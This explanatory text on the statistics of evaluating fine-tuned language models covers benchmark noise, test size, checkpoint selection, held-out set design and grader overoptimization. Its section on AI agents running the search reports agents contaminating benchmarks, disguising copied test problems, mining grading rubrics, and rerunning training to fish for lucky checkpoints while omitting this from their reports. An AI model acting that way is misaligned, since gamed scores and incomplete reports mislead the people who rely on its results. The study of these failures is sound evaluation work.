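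Question noise comes from some questions being harder than others, and run noise comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Suppose a model scores 70%. If it has a 70% chance of passing every question, all the noise is run noise. If it always passes 70% of the questions and always fails the rest, all the noise is question noise. The total variance per question is 0.21 in both cases, so the standard error on 60 questions is 5.9 points. A standard error calculated from one run's results already covers both kinds of noise, so there is no need to add run noise to it.

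Run noise can be large even when the totals look steady. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest of Claude Opus 5 on 18 flawed problems that it should have rejected. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. That was the least stable of eight retests, and most of the others matched almost perfectly. Still, 39% of the verdicts changed without any training, compared with 35% of the contract results. A high number of changed answers is therefore no evidence that training had an effect, which has to be judged by how unevenly the changes split between gains and losses.

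Averaging several runs reduces run noise, which was usually the larger part of the noise in paired comparisons in Wang's data. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from run noise. For two models trained from the same checkpoint and tested on 500 software problems, it was about a sixth of the standard error from run noise. A base model and its fine-tuned version are also closely related, so extra runs should help the contract team considerably.

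Suppose two-thirds of the variance in the contract model's gain is run noise. If the team runs both models ten times and the average gain stays at 15 points, the standard error falls from 7.4 to 4.7 points and the interval narrows to between 6 and 24 points. The team must average the ten results for each question and treat the 60 averages as its data. Treating the answers as 600 separate questions would give a standard error of 2.3 points, half the correct value.

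The third kind of luck comes from the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Training again with a new seed produces a different model. A team can ignore this if it only wants to know whether this saved model is better than the old one. But to claim that its training method adds 15 points, it needs several training runs, because one run could have gone unusually well. If three runs scored 42, 38 and 34, the average gain would be five questions, not nine. In every replication of the access-rule experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, the harm from the flawed grader was less than half that in the original run.

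### Twenty runs of nine models

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores vary between runs on the small mathematics tests that many reinforcement learning papers relied on. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls how a model samples its answers. Results varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each, and by up to 13 points on AMC 2023, which has 40 questions worth 2.5 points each.

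They call this spread a standard deviation, but the upper end is too high for that. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed 9.1 points, even if every question is a coin flip. The figure of 15 is probably the distance between runs. Their later results, from ten runs per model, have standard deviations of up to 8.9 points on the same test, which is within this limit.

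"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" recommends running small benchmarks with at least ten seeds and reporting both the mean and the standard deviation, because averages of one or two runs were very unstable and averages of ten were much steadier. The average score of one small model on AIME 2024 also varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters, so a team should test the models it is comparing on the same machines.

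They then retested published models under one setup, with ten runs on the AIME and AMC tests and three on MATH-500. The table gives the starting model's average score, then the average score of the version trained with reinforcement learning.

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 → 29.7 | 22.3 → 24.7 | 84.9 → 84.2 |
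| FastCuRL | R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 | 84.9 → 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 | 64.3 → 76.5 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |

The first three started from a small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The reported gains for the Open-RS models were 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Among models trained from this starting point, they judged only DeepScaleR's gains to be robust. The distinction is not sharp, since FastCuRL came close to DeepScaleR on most tests.

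DeepScaleR scored 8.3 points higher than its starting model on AIME 2024. The standard deviation between runs was 4.8 points for the starting model and 6.6 for DeepScaleR, so comparing single runs would have given a standard error of 8.2 points from run noise alone, about as large as the gain. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces the standard error to 2.6 points, so the gain is about three standard errors from zero.

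Reinforcement learning did better when it started from base models. Three methods, including LIMR, produced consistent gains, most clearly on the larger tests. On MATH-500, they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% (the baseline the 2025 audit also used) to between 76.5% and 79.4%. These gains were real but smaller than those from the developer's ordinary training, since Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. The exception was Open Reasoner Zero, which beat the instruction-tuned version of its base model on five of the six tests.

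### What more runs cannot fix

LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 but lost about a point on AIME 2025, with each figure averaged over ten runs. More runs on the 2024 questions would have made the gain look more certain, but only new questions could show that it was confined to the 2024 set. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect overfitting to the older test. DeepScaleR's gain is more convincing partly because it appeared on both tests.

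*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) quantifies the sources of error in a small benchmark. The benchmark adapts a detective board game into 37 questions across 11 cases, and an automatic grader gives each answer 0 to 3 points. Five full runs of the two main models showed a standard deviation between runs of 0.08. Scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.89, and dividing by √37 gives a standard error of 0.15 from the choice of questions. The squares of independent errors add, so the total standard error for a single run is √(0.08² + 0.15²) = 0.17.

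Averaging five runs reduces the total only to about 0.15, and it would still be about 0.15 with a thousand runs. The true figure may be higher because questions about the same case are unlikely to be independent.

Leelawat and Griffin treated differences of less than 0.17 between prompts as unlikely to be meaningful. This threshold is a rough guide at best. It is one standard error of a single score, but a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. However, the prompts were tested on the same questions, so a paired comparison would cancel much of the noise from the questions.

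Comparing a model with people adds another source of error, the choice of participants. GPT-4.1 scored at the 53rd percentile of human performance, estimated from five participants. The 95% interval was 45 to 61 from variation between model runs alone, 34 to 71 from the choice of questions alone, and 1 to 82 from the choice of participants alone. With all three included, it was 0 to 91. Running the model more times would not reduce the error from having only five participants.

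### How many questions a team needs

A team can estimate in advance how long its test should be. It needs the smallest gain that it wants to detect, $\delta$, and a guess at the share of questions whose result will change in either direction, $\psi$. The number of questions for a paired comparison is then approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

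The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning the test detects a real gain of size $\delta$ four times out of five. In the contract test, 21 of the 60 results changed, so $\psi$ is 0.35.

| True gain | Questions needed if 35% change | Questions needed if 20% change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,100 | 630 |
| 10 points | 270 | 155 |
| 15 points | 120 | 68 |

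Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. On a 60-question test where 35% of the results change after training, a model that is truly 15 points better has only about a 50% chance of showing a significant gain. If it is 5 points better, the chance is about 10%. A result that isn't significant on such a test is therefore weak evidence that training failed.

Repeated runs can partly make up for having few questions, because averaging makes the differences between the models less noisy. In Wang's example, two models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems need to differ by 11 points for a significant result if the analysis uses one run and ignores pairing. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing with many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. For a team with an automatic grader, ten runs cost far less than having lawyers write ten times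 as many questions. However, extra runs don't reduce the noise that comes from the choice of questions.

### Why significant gains on short tests are too large

A gain on a small benchmark is statistically significant only if it is large. If the results change on 21 of 60 questions, the bell-curve test requires a net gain of at least nine questions, or 15 points, and the exact test requires at least 11, or about 18 points. If the true gain from training is 5 points, any significant measured gain will therefore be at least three times the true gain.

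Suppose many teams train models that are truly 5 points better, and each tests its model on 60 questions. About one team in ten gets a significant gain or loss. By the bell-curve approximation, the significant gains average 18 or 19 points, nearly four times the true gain. About 1 in 23 of the significant results is a loss, which wrongly suggests that training made the model worse. Even though every team is honest, readers who see only the significant results will think the gain is about 18 points.

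The calculation suggests that when power is low, a large measured gain is more likely to be a modest real gain enlarged by chance. This contradicts the usual intuition that a significant result from a small test is especially impressive because the effect showed despite the noise. The contract team should expect its gain to shrink if it writes another 60 questions, even if the improvement is real.

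### When a few questions are enough

Small tests can detect large gains. A test needs only about 20 questions to have 80% power to detect a 40-point gain when 45% of results change. Open Reasoner Zero raised its base model's score on the 40 AMC questions from 30.0% to 59.5%. That gain would be 2.8 standard errors from zero even if each score had come from a single run and the models had faced different questions.

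A smaller gain can be stronger evidence of improvement than a larger one if fewer answers got worse. If the contract model had gone from 33 to 39 by fixing six answers and spoiling none, the exact p-value would be 0.031. That is stronger evidence than the actual result, a gain of nine in which six answers got worse. We would still know little about how large the improvement was.

A small set can also be enough for a coarse judgment, such as roughly where a model belongs among others. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Xiao, Su and colleagues, 2025) placed five new models on a scale formed by six OpenAI models whose scores ranged from 14% to 82%. It used questions chosen to separate models well and tested each OpenAI model ten times on every question. With 20 questions, the most likely position for each new model had a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer, the most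 likely position for one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had a probability below 50%. Even a 65% probability leaves about one chance in three that the model belongs elsewhere, and the gaps on that scale are often wider than the gain from a typical fine-tuning run.

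## Selection effects and the design of a held-out set

The calculations so far assume that the contract team trained one model, wrote its questions without looking at anyone's answers, and ran the test once. Few projects work like that. Training produces a series of checkpoints, people prefer questions that look hard, and teams tend to run their own tests whenever they want to check progress. Each of these inflates the reported gain, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for any of them.

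### Reporting the best of several attempts

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each measured score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. One of the ten will land well above its true score by luck. On average, the best of $k$ such scores is

$$E[\text{best}] = \mu + m_k\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the true score, $\sigma$ is the noise and $m_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard bell curve. For ten draws $m_k$ is 1.54, so the best score is 7.7 points too high on average. With two attempts the excess is 2.8 points, and with 50 it is 11.2. The excess grows slowly with the number of attempts but in direct proportion to the noise, so it is worst on short tests.

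Checkpoints tested on the same 60 questions share some of their noise. If the questions happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, which gives no checkpoint an advantage. Only the noise that differs between checkpoints affects selection. If half the variance is shared, the excess falls from 7.7 to 5.4 points.

Checkpoints may also differ in quality. If their true scores vary as much as the noise does, with a standard deviation of 5 points each, the top-scoring checkpoint leads the average by about 11 points, and half of that lead is real. Choosing the checkpoint with the best score is therefore sensible, but it is a mistake to report the score used to select it, because the other half of the lead is noise.

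Suppose the contract team's records show ten checkpoints with 42, 40, 39, 39, 38, 38, 37, 37, 36 and 34 correct answers, with no trend over training. The average is 38 and the standard deviation is 2.2 questions. If all ten checkpoints were equally good, noise of that size would typically put the best one about 3.4 questions above the average, close to the actual lead of four. The best estimate of the gain is therefore about five questions, based on the average checkpoint, rather than nine, based on the best one.

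Rao and Callison-Burch reported the best of ten checkpoints on 81 prompts. They did not publish enough detail to correct exactly for this selection, but its possible effect is easy to estimate. A score of 30 out of 81 has a standard error of 4.3 prompts. Picking the best of ten equally good checkpoints with independent noise would add 6.7 prompts, compared with a total reported gain of nine. The 6.7 figure is close to a worst case, because the checkpoints all faced the same prompts and the early ones had received less training.

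Selection also invalidates p-values. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, split equally between gains and losses, shows a false gain 2.5% of the time. If training does nothing and the team makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one shows a significant gain is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. A crude but safe correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of attempts. With ten attempts, the contract model's exact p-value of 0.078 would become 0.78.

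A team can avoid this selection effect by deciding in advance which checkpoint it will report. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports only results from the last checkpoint. The training program scored the test questions once per epoch (one pass through the training data) for the logs, but nobody used those scores to choose a checkpoint. Alternatively, a team can choose the checkpoint using validation questions, a separate set reserved for such choices. Selection still inflates the chosen checkpoint's validation score, but not its score on the untouched test questions.

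Readers can check for selection if the team publishes the results of every attempt. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods by which models improve themselves, comes with the number of samples drawn and the number correct for each problem at each checkpoint. Readers can use these counts to see whether the reported checkpoint scored well above the others or only slightly above them. To check whether the grader was right, they would need the answers themselves, which fill about 15 gigabytes and are available only on request.

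### Building a test from questions the base model failed

A team that wants a hard test may write 120 questions, run the base model once, and keep the 60 it got wrong. The recorded baseline is then 0 out of 60. If the base model has a 50% chance of passing each question, it will get about 30 of the 60 right on the next run without any training. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens because some of the failures on the first run were due to chance.

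The size of the rebound depends on how the base model's chance of passing, $p$, varies between questions. The expected score on a rerun is

$$\frac{\text{mean of } p(1-p)}{\text{mean of } (1-p)}$$

with both averages taken over all the questions written. If the model always fails half of them and passes the other half 50% of the time, the failed questions come back at 17%. If every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally common, they come back at 33%. Keeping only questions that the model failed three times in a row lowers that to 20%, but does not remove it.

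Running the base model again on the chosen questions corrects the baseline score, but the test still contains few questions that the base model reliably gets right, so any damage from training is hard to see. In the contract results, six answers went from right to wrong. A test made only of the 27 questions that the base model failed would leave out all six and show a rise from 0 to 15 correct answers (0% to 56%).

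The same thing happens in reverse when a team looks at the trained model's failures and throws out the questions that now seem unfair. Some of them probably are unfair, but the team isn't looking as hard for unfair questions among those the model passed. The safe procedure is to have someone judge every question without knowing which model passed it. A team that wants only hard questions can ask a lawyer to rate them, or keep those that an unrelated model failed.

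### Running the same test again and again

A test can leak into a model even if none of its questions appear in the training data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout data, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier that scored over 63% on the holdout data.

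The analyst had used the holdout set only to confirm hunches, but that still meant using the same data to make choices and to evaluate the result. A developer does much the same by trying a change to the contract model's prompt, keeping it if the score on the 60 questions goes up, and moving on to the next change. Cross-validation, which rotates the data between training and testing, would not have helped, because the same data would still have served both purposes.

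The paper also gives a simple argument for why the amount of feedback matters. If a team has received $k$ yes-or-no answers about its test set, there are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers, and the chance of a false result grows by at most that factor. Three yes-or-no answers turn a 1% false-alarm rate into 8% at worst. Three exact scores out of 60 allow 61³ sequences, or about 227,000, which makes the bound useless. The actual harm is usually far smaller than this upper limit, but the argument still favors getting only coarse feedback from a test set.

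Dwork and colleagues built a reusable holdout on this idea. The analyst can use the holdout data only through a program called Thresholdout, which compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout data. If the two are close (within about 0.04 in the experiment), it returns the training score, and the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering. This prevented the overfitting in the coin-flip experiment, but the method needs a lot of data. Its error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples, which is 13 points for 60 questions, and the constants in the proof make the error bound larger still.

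*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competition leaderboards. A new score appears only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, which stops people from chasing small fluctuations. Otherwise the old score stays up. With a margin of five questions, a contract team whose best result was 33 would see 33 again after a checkpoint scored 37. Under this rule, the largest possible error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas a determined entrant can make it grow with the square root on a leaderboard that posts every score. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, limits how often people can submit and decides the final ranking on a part of the test set that gives no feedback during the contest.

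These defenses guard against the worst case, and ordinary use seems to do less damage. Blum and Hardt examined real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality and found little overfitting, with errors on the public leaderboard mostly within the range expected by chance. The research group Epoch AI tested leading models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that most of the scores reported by developers closely matched its own. This suggests that most of the reported scores didn't come from lucky runs, but it doesn't rule out tuning to the questions, since Epoch AI used the same ones.

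Neither result transfers well to a test of a few dozen questions, where each score is much noisier. LIMR's ten-point gain on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 is a more worrying precedent, because it disappeared on AIME 2025.

### How much of a selected gain survived on 500 new tasks

Lumer, Sen and colleagues measured the loss directly in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (October 2026). They used an automatic search to improve the prompts of an agent that looks up news articles and writes reports with citations, without changing the model's weights. One language model read the agent's attempts and rewrote its prompts, and other models scored the results. A wrong answer got zero, and a right one got a score between 0 and 1 depending on its citations. This is not reinforcement fine-tuning, but the selection problem is the same because a search proposes versions, a noisy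 grader scores them on a small set, and the highest-scoring one is selected.

The search used 24 training tasks, plus 24 validation tasks for choosing the winner. The final test had 500 tasks on 254 topics, and no topic appeared in more than one of the three sets. Lumer and colleagues ran the whole search three times with different seeds.

| Search | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks | Difference |
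|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

All three test gains are clearly above zero, so the search did improve the agent. But on average, only half of the validation gain carried over to the test, and a team that reported only its validation gain after the first search would have overstated the improvement by a factor of 2.6.

Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were training questions and their answers, so Lumer and colleagues tested whether memorization explained the gain. They ran the old and new prompts on the 24 training questions, and the new prompt scored 0.090 higher. That was hardly more than its gain on new topics, so the copied answers contributed little. The copied answers could not have inflated the validation score anyway, because the validation and training tasks shared no topics.

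The study attributes the difference to selection under a noisy judge, and the size of the difference is roughly consistent with that. The test results imply that the reward on a single task has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The first search produced six rewritten versions. Picking the best of six equally good versions would inflate the winning score by up to 0.08, two-thirds of the 0.123 difference, and chance in the choice of tasks could easily account for the rest. Lumer and colleagues did not try a larger validation set, which would have tested their explanation directly.

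A validation gain can even accompany a loss on new tasks. In a further experiment, the model that rewrote the prompts saw only a single number for each attempt, instead of comments on each aspect of the citations. The average validation gain was 0.040, but the score on 120 new tasks fell by 0.021. That average comes from only two searches, so the loss may be noise. The search was also partly unnecessary. A prompt containing just the general rules it had found, such as one claim per citation, recovered 57% of the gain on 100 tasks, although with a wide margin of error.

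### When an AI agent runs the search

Teams increasingly hand both training and testing to an AI agent, which can make far more attempts than a person and also writes the report. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one GPU, and told them to raise the score by any means except training on the test data or substituting another model. A language model then audited the agents' code and data.

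In an extended round of evaluations, the audit flagged 23 cases of contamination by five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest overall score, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. Some agents loaded the benchmark and trained on it. Others pasted test questions into scripts labeled as generators of synthetic examples. The auditor was a language model and may have missed cases or raised false alarms, but several of the scripts contained comments describing what the code did, such as "EXACT BFCL sample 69 and 70 prompts" (BFCL is a benchmark that tests how well models call software functions).

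At least one kind of contamination could have been an honest mistake. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on BFCL's evaluation questions, which the public copy stores in a section labeled "train". Another kind is common among human developers. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up which test questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. This keeps the test questions themselves out of the training data, but the score on them no longer measures performance on new questions.

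Agents also exploit luck between runs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. When progress stalled, both agents reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. After Epoch AI set aside the gains from reruns and accounted for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved none.

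An agent's write-up is therefore not enough to establish how many attempts the agent made. The record of computing time is more reliable. If one training run takes four hours and the project used 80 hours, there were about 20 runs. A person should also keep the final test on a machine that the agent can't reach, and run it once on the model that the agent submits.

### Degrees of separation

Test questions can be new in several ways, and each way rules out different shortcuts.

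| What is new in the test | Example for contract review | What can no longer explain a gain |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | New questions about contracts used in training | Memorized answers to training questions |
| The documents or topics | Contracts that appear nowhere in training | Facts learned about particular contracts |
| The date | Contracts signed after the base model's release | Text that the base model saw before fine-tuning |
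| The author | Questions by another lawyer or another model | Habits of whoever wrote the training questions |

How much the held-out questions should differ from the training questions depends on the claim. A company that will use the model only on its own standard lease can reasonably test it on new questions about that lease. If customers will upload their own contracts, the team has to split by contract, so that all questions about one document fall on the same side. Lumer and colleagues split by article, and they also measured the gain under a looser split. The gain was 0.112 on 96 new questions about the training topics, compared with 0.079 on new topics. A larger gain on the training topics is expected, but the difference is no larger than the standard error of the 0.112 figure.

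Separation matters most when a model wrote the questions. Suppose the contract team generates 300 questions with a language model and sets aside 60 at random. Model output is often repetitive, so the 300 may be variations on 30 patterns, such as "how many days' notice must the tenant give", with ten questions each. A held-out question then has on average seven close relatives in the training set, and the chance that it has none is negligible. The test therefore measures little beyond performance on those 30 patterns, even though the split is random and every question is worded differently.

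The same problem limits a check by Wang and Heckel, who adapted models on one half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other. Two random halves are so alike that the check could not have revealed whether a model had adapted to MATH-500 as a whole.

Having a different lawyer write the questions costs more, and the new questions may be harder. The base model must therefore take the new test too, so that the team can compare gains rather than scores. Editing existing material is a cheaper way to make the new test differ from the original. The team can take a contract, change the notice period from 30 days to 47, and see whether the model reads the clause or repeats the usual figure.

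One set of 60 questions at the degree that matches the claim is more useful than a set of 15 at every degree. With 15 questions in each set, noise would hide the decline in the gain from one degree to the next.

### Training on the test and gaining nothing

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much a model would gain by cheating. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another copy, the "oracle", on the test questions themselves, then scored both on the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is the oracle's advantage as a share of its score:

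$$\text{OPG} = \frac{\text{oracle's score} - \text{normally trained model's score}}{\text{oracle's score}}$$

With reinforcement learning there was almost no advantage. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over ten runs of each test:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the training questions | Trained on the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
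| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |

A smaller model and a fourth benchmark gave similar results, with the gap never above 1.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a test on unseen questions no longer provides much evidence about whether reinforcement learning generalizes.

That conclusion is partly right. If the test questions are so similar to the training questions that training on them brings no extra benefit, a good score is evidence only about that kind of question. But the result doesn't show that the gains are false. The normally trained model improved by 5 points on MATH questions it had never seen, and a held-out test is meant to measure that kind of improvement. We would also expect a small gap if the model had learned something general, which would be a good outcome.

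The training method is another possible explanation. Reinforcement learning reinforces only answers that the model wrote itself, so it leaves much less room for memorizing a test than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies answers it is given. Consistent with this, training on a tenth of the MATH training questions produced nearly the full gain, 73.6%. The experiment did not cover long training on a few dozen questions, which could still lead to memorization.

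Chen and colleagues did find a large gap with supervised fine-tuning, but it is hard to interpret because both kinds of training lowered the model's score. On MATH, the same 7B model scored 68.8% before fine-tuning, 42.0% after fine-tuning on worked solutions to the training questions, and 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test answers.

Their experiment on distance from the training data is more useful for designing a test. They trained models on 2,000 problems with similar content and tested them on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems than the one before. The 7B model's gain fell from 7.25 points on the closest set to 6.5, 5 and 1.25, and on the farthest set the model lost 2.5 points. The 3B model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. A loss of 2.5 points on 80 problems is two problems, so the reversal could be chance, but the decline appeared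 in both models. With a random split, they would have measured only the gain on problems similar to the training set.

The paper also has a selection effect in its experiment on the difficulty of training problems. Chen and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by its accuracy on a balanced test set, then reported accuracy on the same set, so each score is probably a little too high. The comparison between the models is more reliable than the scores themselves, as long as each model had a similar number of checkpoints to choose from.

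### Near-duplicates and secrecy

Splitting by contract doesn't help if the same lease appears twice under different names. Standard clauses recur across thousands of agreements, and public datasets contain material copied from one another. One agent in PostTrainBench trained on a general collection of coding examples that turned out to include problems derived from its target test.

Searching for identical text misses copies that have been slightly edited. In one PostTrainBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a sensible filter that rejected any training example defining a function with the same name as one in the test. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems and added "_custom" to the function names without changing the logic. The first run's filter looked for the exact name followed by a bracket, so it would have missed these copies.

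With only 60 test questions, a person can spot overlap with the training data better than any filter. A program that measures similarity of meaning finds the three closest training questions for each test question, and a lawyer reads the 180 pairs and marks those where knowing one answer would give away the other. That takes a few hours. If 12 of the 60 questions have a match, the team should report the gain with and without them. A gain of nine that comes mostly from those 12 questions is weak evidence of improvement on the other 48.

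The questions that pass this check should stay secret, and so should their rubrics, which state what earns a pass. In PostTrainBench, an agent using the model Kimi K2.5 read the evaluation files of a medical benchmark, extracted the themes and grading criteria, and wrote training data to match. So the test files should not be in the same folder as the training code, and the people who write training examples should not read them. A team can still publish a few sample questions to show readers what the test is like, if it leaves them out of the score.

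### Dividing a small pool of questions

Suppose the contract team has 200 questions about 100 contracts, two per contract. It needs some for training, some for choosing a checkpoint and some for the final test. The final test should get the largest share, because its size determines how small a gain the team can detect. At the rate of change seen in the contract results, detecting a 15-point gain takes about 120 questions. That leaves 50 for training and 30 for choosing a checkpoint, with both questions about a contract kept in the same group. Lumer and colleagues gave the test a much larger share, using 48 tasks for the search and 500 for the test.

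With only 30 validation questions, each checkpoint's score has a standard error of about 8 points, so the team may miss its best checkpoint. This matters little if the checkpoints are about equally good, and the final test gives an unbiased score for the chosen checkpoint either way. A team that is content to use the last checkpoint and default settings can skip validation and move the 30 questions to the test.

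Five-fold cross-validation lets the team use all 200 questions for testing. The team divides them into five groups of 40, trains five models, each on four of the groups, and tests each model on the group left out of its training. This requires five training runs, and the result describes the training method rather than any one of the five models. The team also has to fix its settings beforehand, for the reason shown by the coin-flip experiment.

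However the team divides the questions, it leaves the final test untouched until it has written down which checkpoint, prompt and grader it will use and how many runs it will average. The team then runs the test and reports the result, even a disappointing one. If the team keeps working on the model after seeing the score, the test becomes a validation set, because the score can now influence the team's choices.

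The original 60 contract questions have probably reached that point. Checking the baseline meant reading the 27 answers that the base model got wrong, and anyone who has read them will find it hard not to think of them when writing the next training examples. The questions are still useful for development, but the next claim should be tested on new ones. The team should also run the base model and the previous release on the new set, because its questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, and a score of 45 on one set can't be compared with 42 on another.

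## Why training against a grader raises its score more than quality

Suppose the contract team writes 60 new questions, chooses the checkpoint in advance, runs both models several times, and still finds a gain of nine. Memorized questions and a lucky checkpoint can't explain that gain. But the training grader also marked the new answers, and training increases whatever that grader rewards, including bad answers it mistakenly scores well.

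### Choosing the answer with the best score

A simple model splits an answer's score $S$ into its quality $Q$ and the grader's error $E$:

$$S = Q + E$$

The error is positive when the grader is too generous and negative when it is too harsh. Unlike the noise in a short test, it can be the same on every run. If a grader consistently scores confident-sounding answers as more accurate than they are, averaging more runs does not remove the error.

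Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a question and the team keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's quality plus the grader's error. Quality and error are unrelated, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one unit, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77, so the best score is on average about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 units above the mean. Errors cause half of the variation in scores, so on average they account for half of that lead. The chosen answer is therefore only about 1.25 units better than average, while with a perfect grader it would be about 1.77 units better.

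For any other spread of errors, the share of the lead that is real is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(E)}$$

If the grader's errors have half the standard deviation of quality, then on average 80% of a high-scoring answer's lead over the mean reflects quality, and the rest is grader error. The best-scoring of several checkpoints also tends to have an inflated score, because choosing by score favors checkpoints whose errors happened to raise it.

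A longer search widens the gap between score and quality but does not make the chosen answer worse on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers scores about 4.6 units above the average answer and is about 2.3 units better in quality. Under these assumptions, expected quality always rises with the score, and the score overstates the improvement by a constant factor. Expected quality can fall as the score rises only if one of the assumptions fails.

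### When a few errors are enormous

One assumption is that very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that a glitch in the grader adds 10 units to one answer in 1,000, regardless of its quality. A batch of 16 answers will seldom contain such an answer, but a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, which will almost certainly get the highest score. The highest-scoring answer of 1,000 is then only about 1.0 unit better than average, which is worse than the 1.2 for the highest-scoring answer of 16.

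Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If a grader's errors are heavy-tailed, there is always a rarer and larger error to find. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are unrelated to quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, answers chosen for ever higher scores end up no better than average. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the same procedure improves quality without limit.

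They also checked two reward models for heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 passages written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Tests on random text gave a similar result for one reward model and an ambiguous result for the other. These tests measured scores, not errors, but heavy-tailed errors would normally show up in the scores. A grader that returns only pass or fail can't make an enormous error on any single answer, so heavy tails are not the contract team's main worry.

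The assumption that errors are unrelated to quality is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues describe a grader that scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, so it looks unbiased, but the highest scores go to mediocre answers that it happens to overrate, because only mediocre answers can score far above their true quality.

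### How training changes the error rate

Training changes which answers the policy writes, whereas picking the best of 16 answers leaves the policy unchanged. Because training reinforces answers the grader wrongly credits along with those that deserve to pass, the grader can make more mistakes late in training than at the start.

Suppose a lawyer finds that 30 of the base model's 60 answers are good. The grader passes all 30, plus 3 of the 30 bad answers, which gives the reported score of 33. It agrees with the lawyer on 57 of the 60 answers, so the team could fairly call it 95% accurate.

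After training, the grader passes 42 answers. If it still passes 10% of bad answers, the policy now has 40 good answers and 2 false credits, and the real gain of ten is slightly larger than the reported gain of nine. But suppose the policy has learned to mention every clause that might be relevant, and the grader now passes 40% of bad answers. Then the 42 passes are 30 good answers and 12 false credits, and the model has not improved. The team would report 33 and 42 either way. Mahmoud and colleagues measured a rise of this kind in rubric grading.

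Grader overfitting carries over to held-out questions because false credit comes from a habit of the policy combined with a weakness of the grader, and neither is tied to a particular question. For example, a policy that earns false credit by listing every clause of a lease can do so just as well on a lease it has never seen, as long as the same grader marks the answer.

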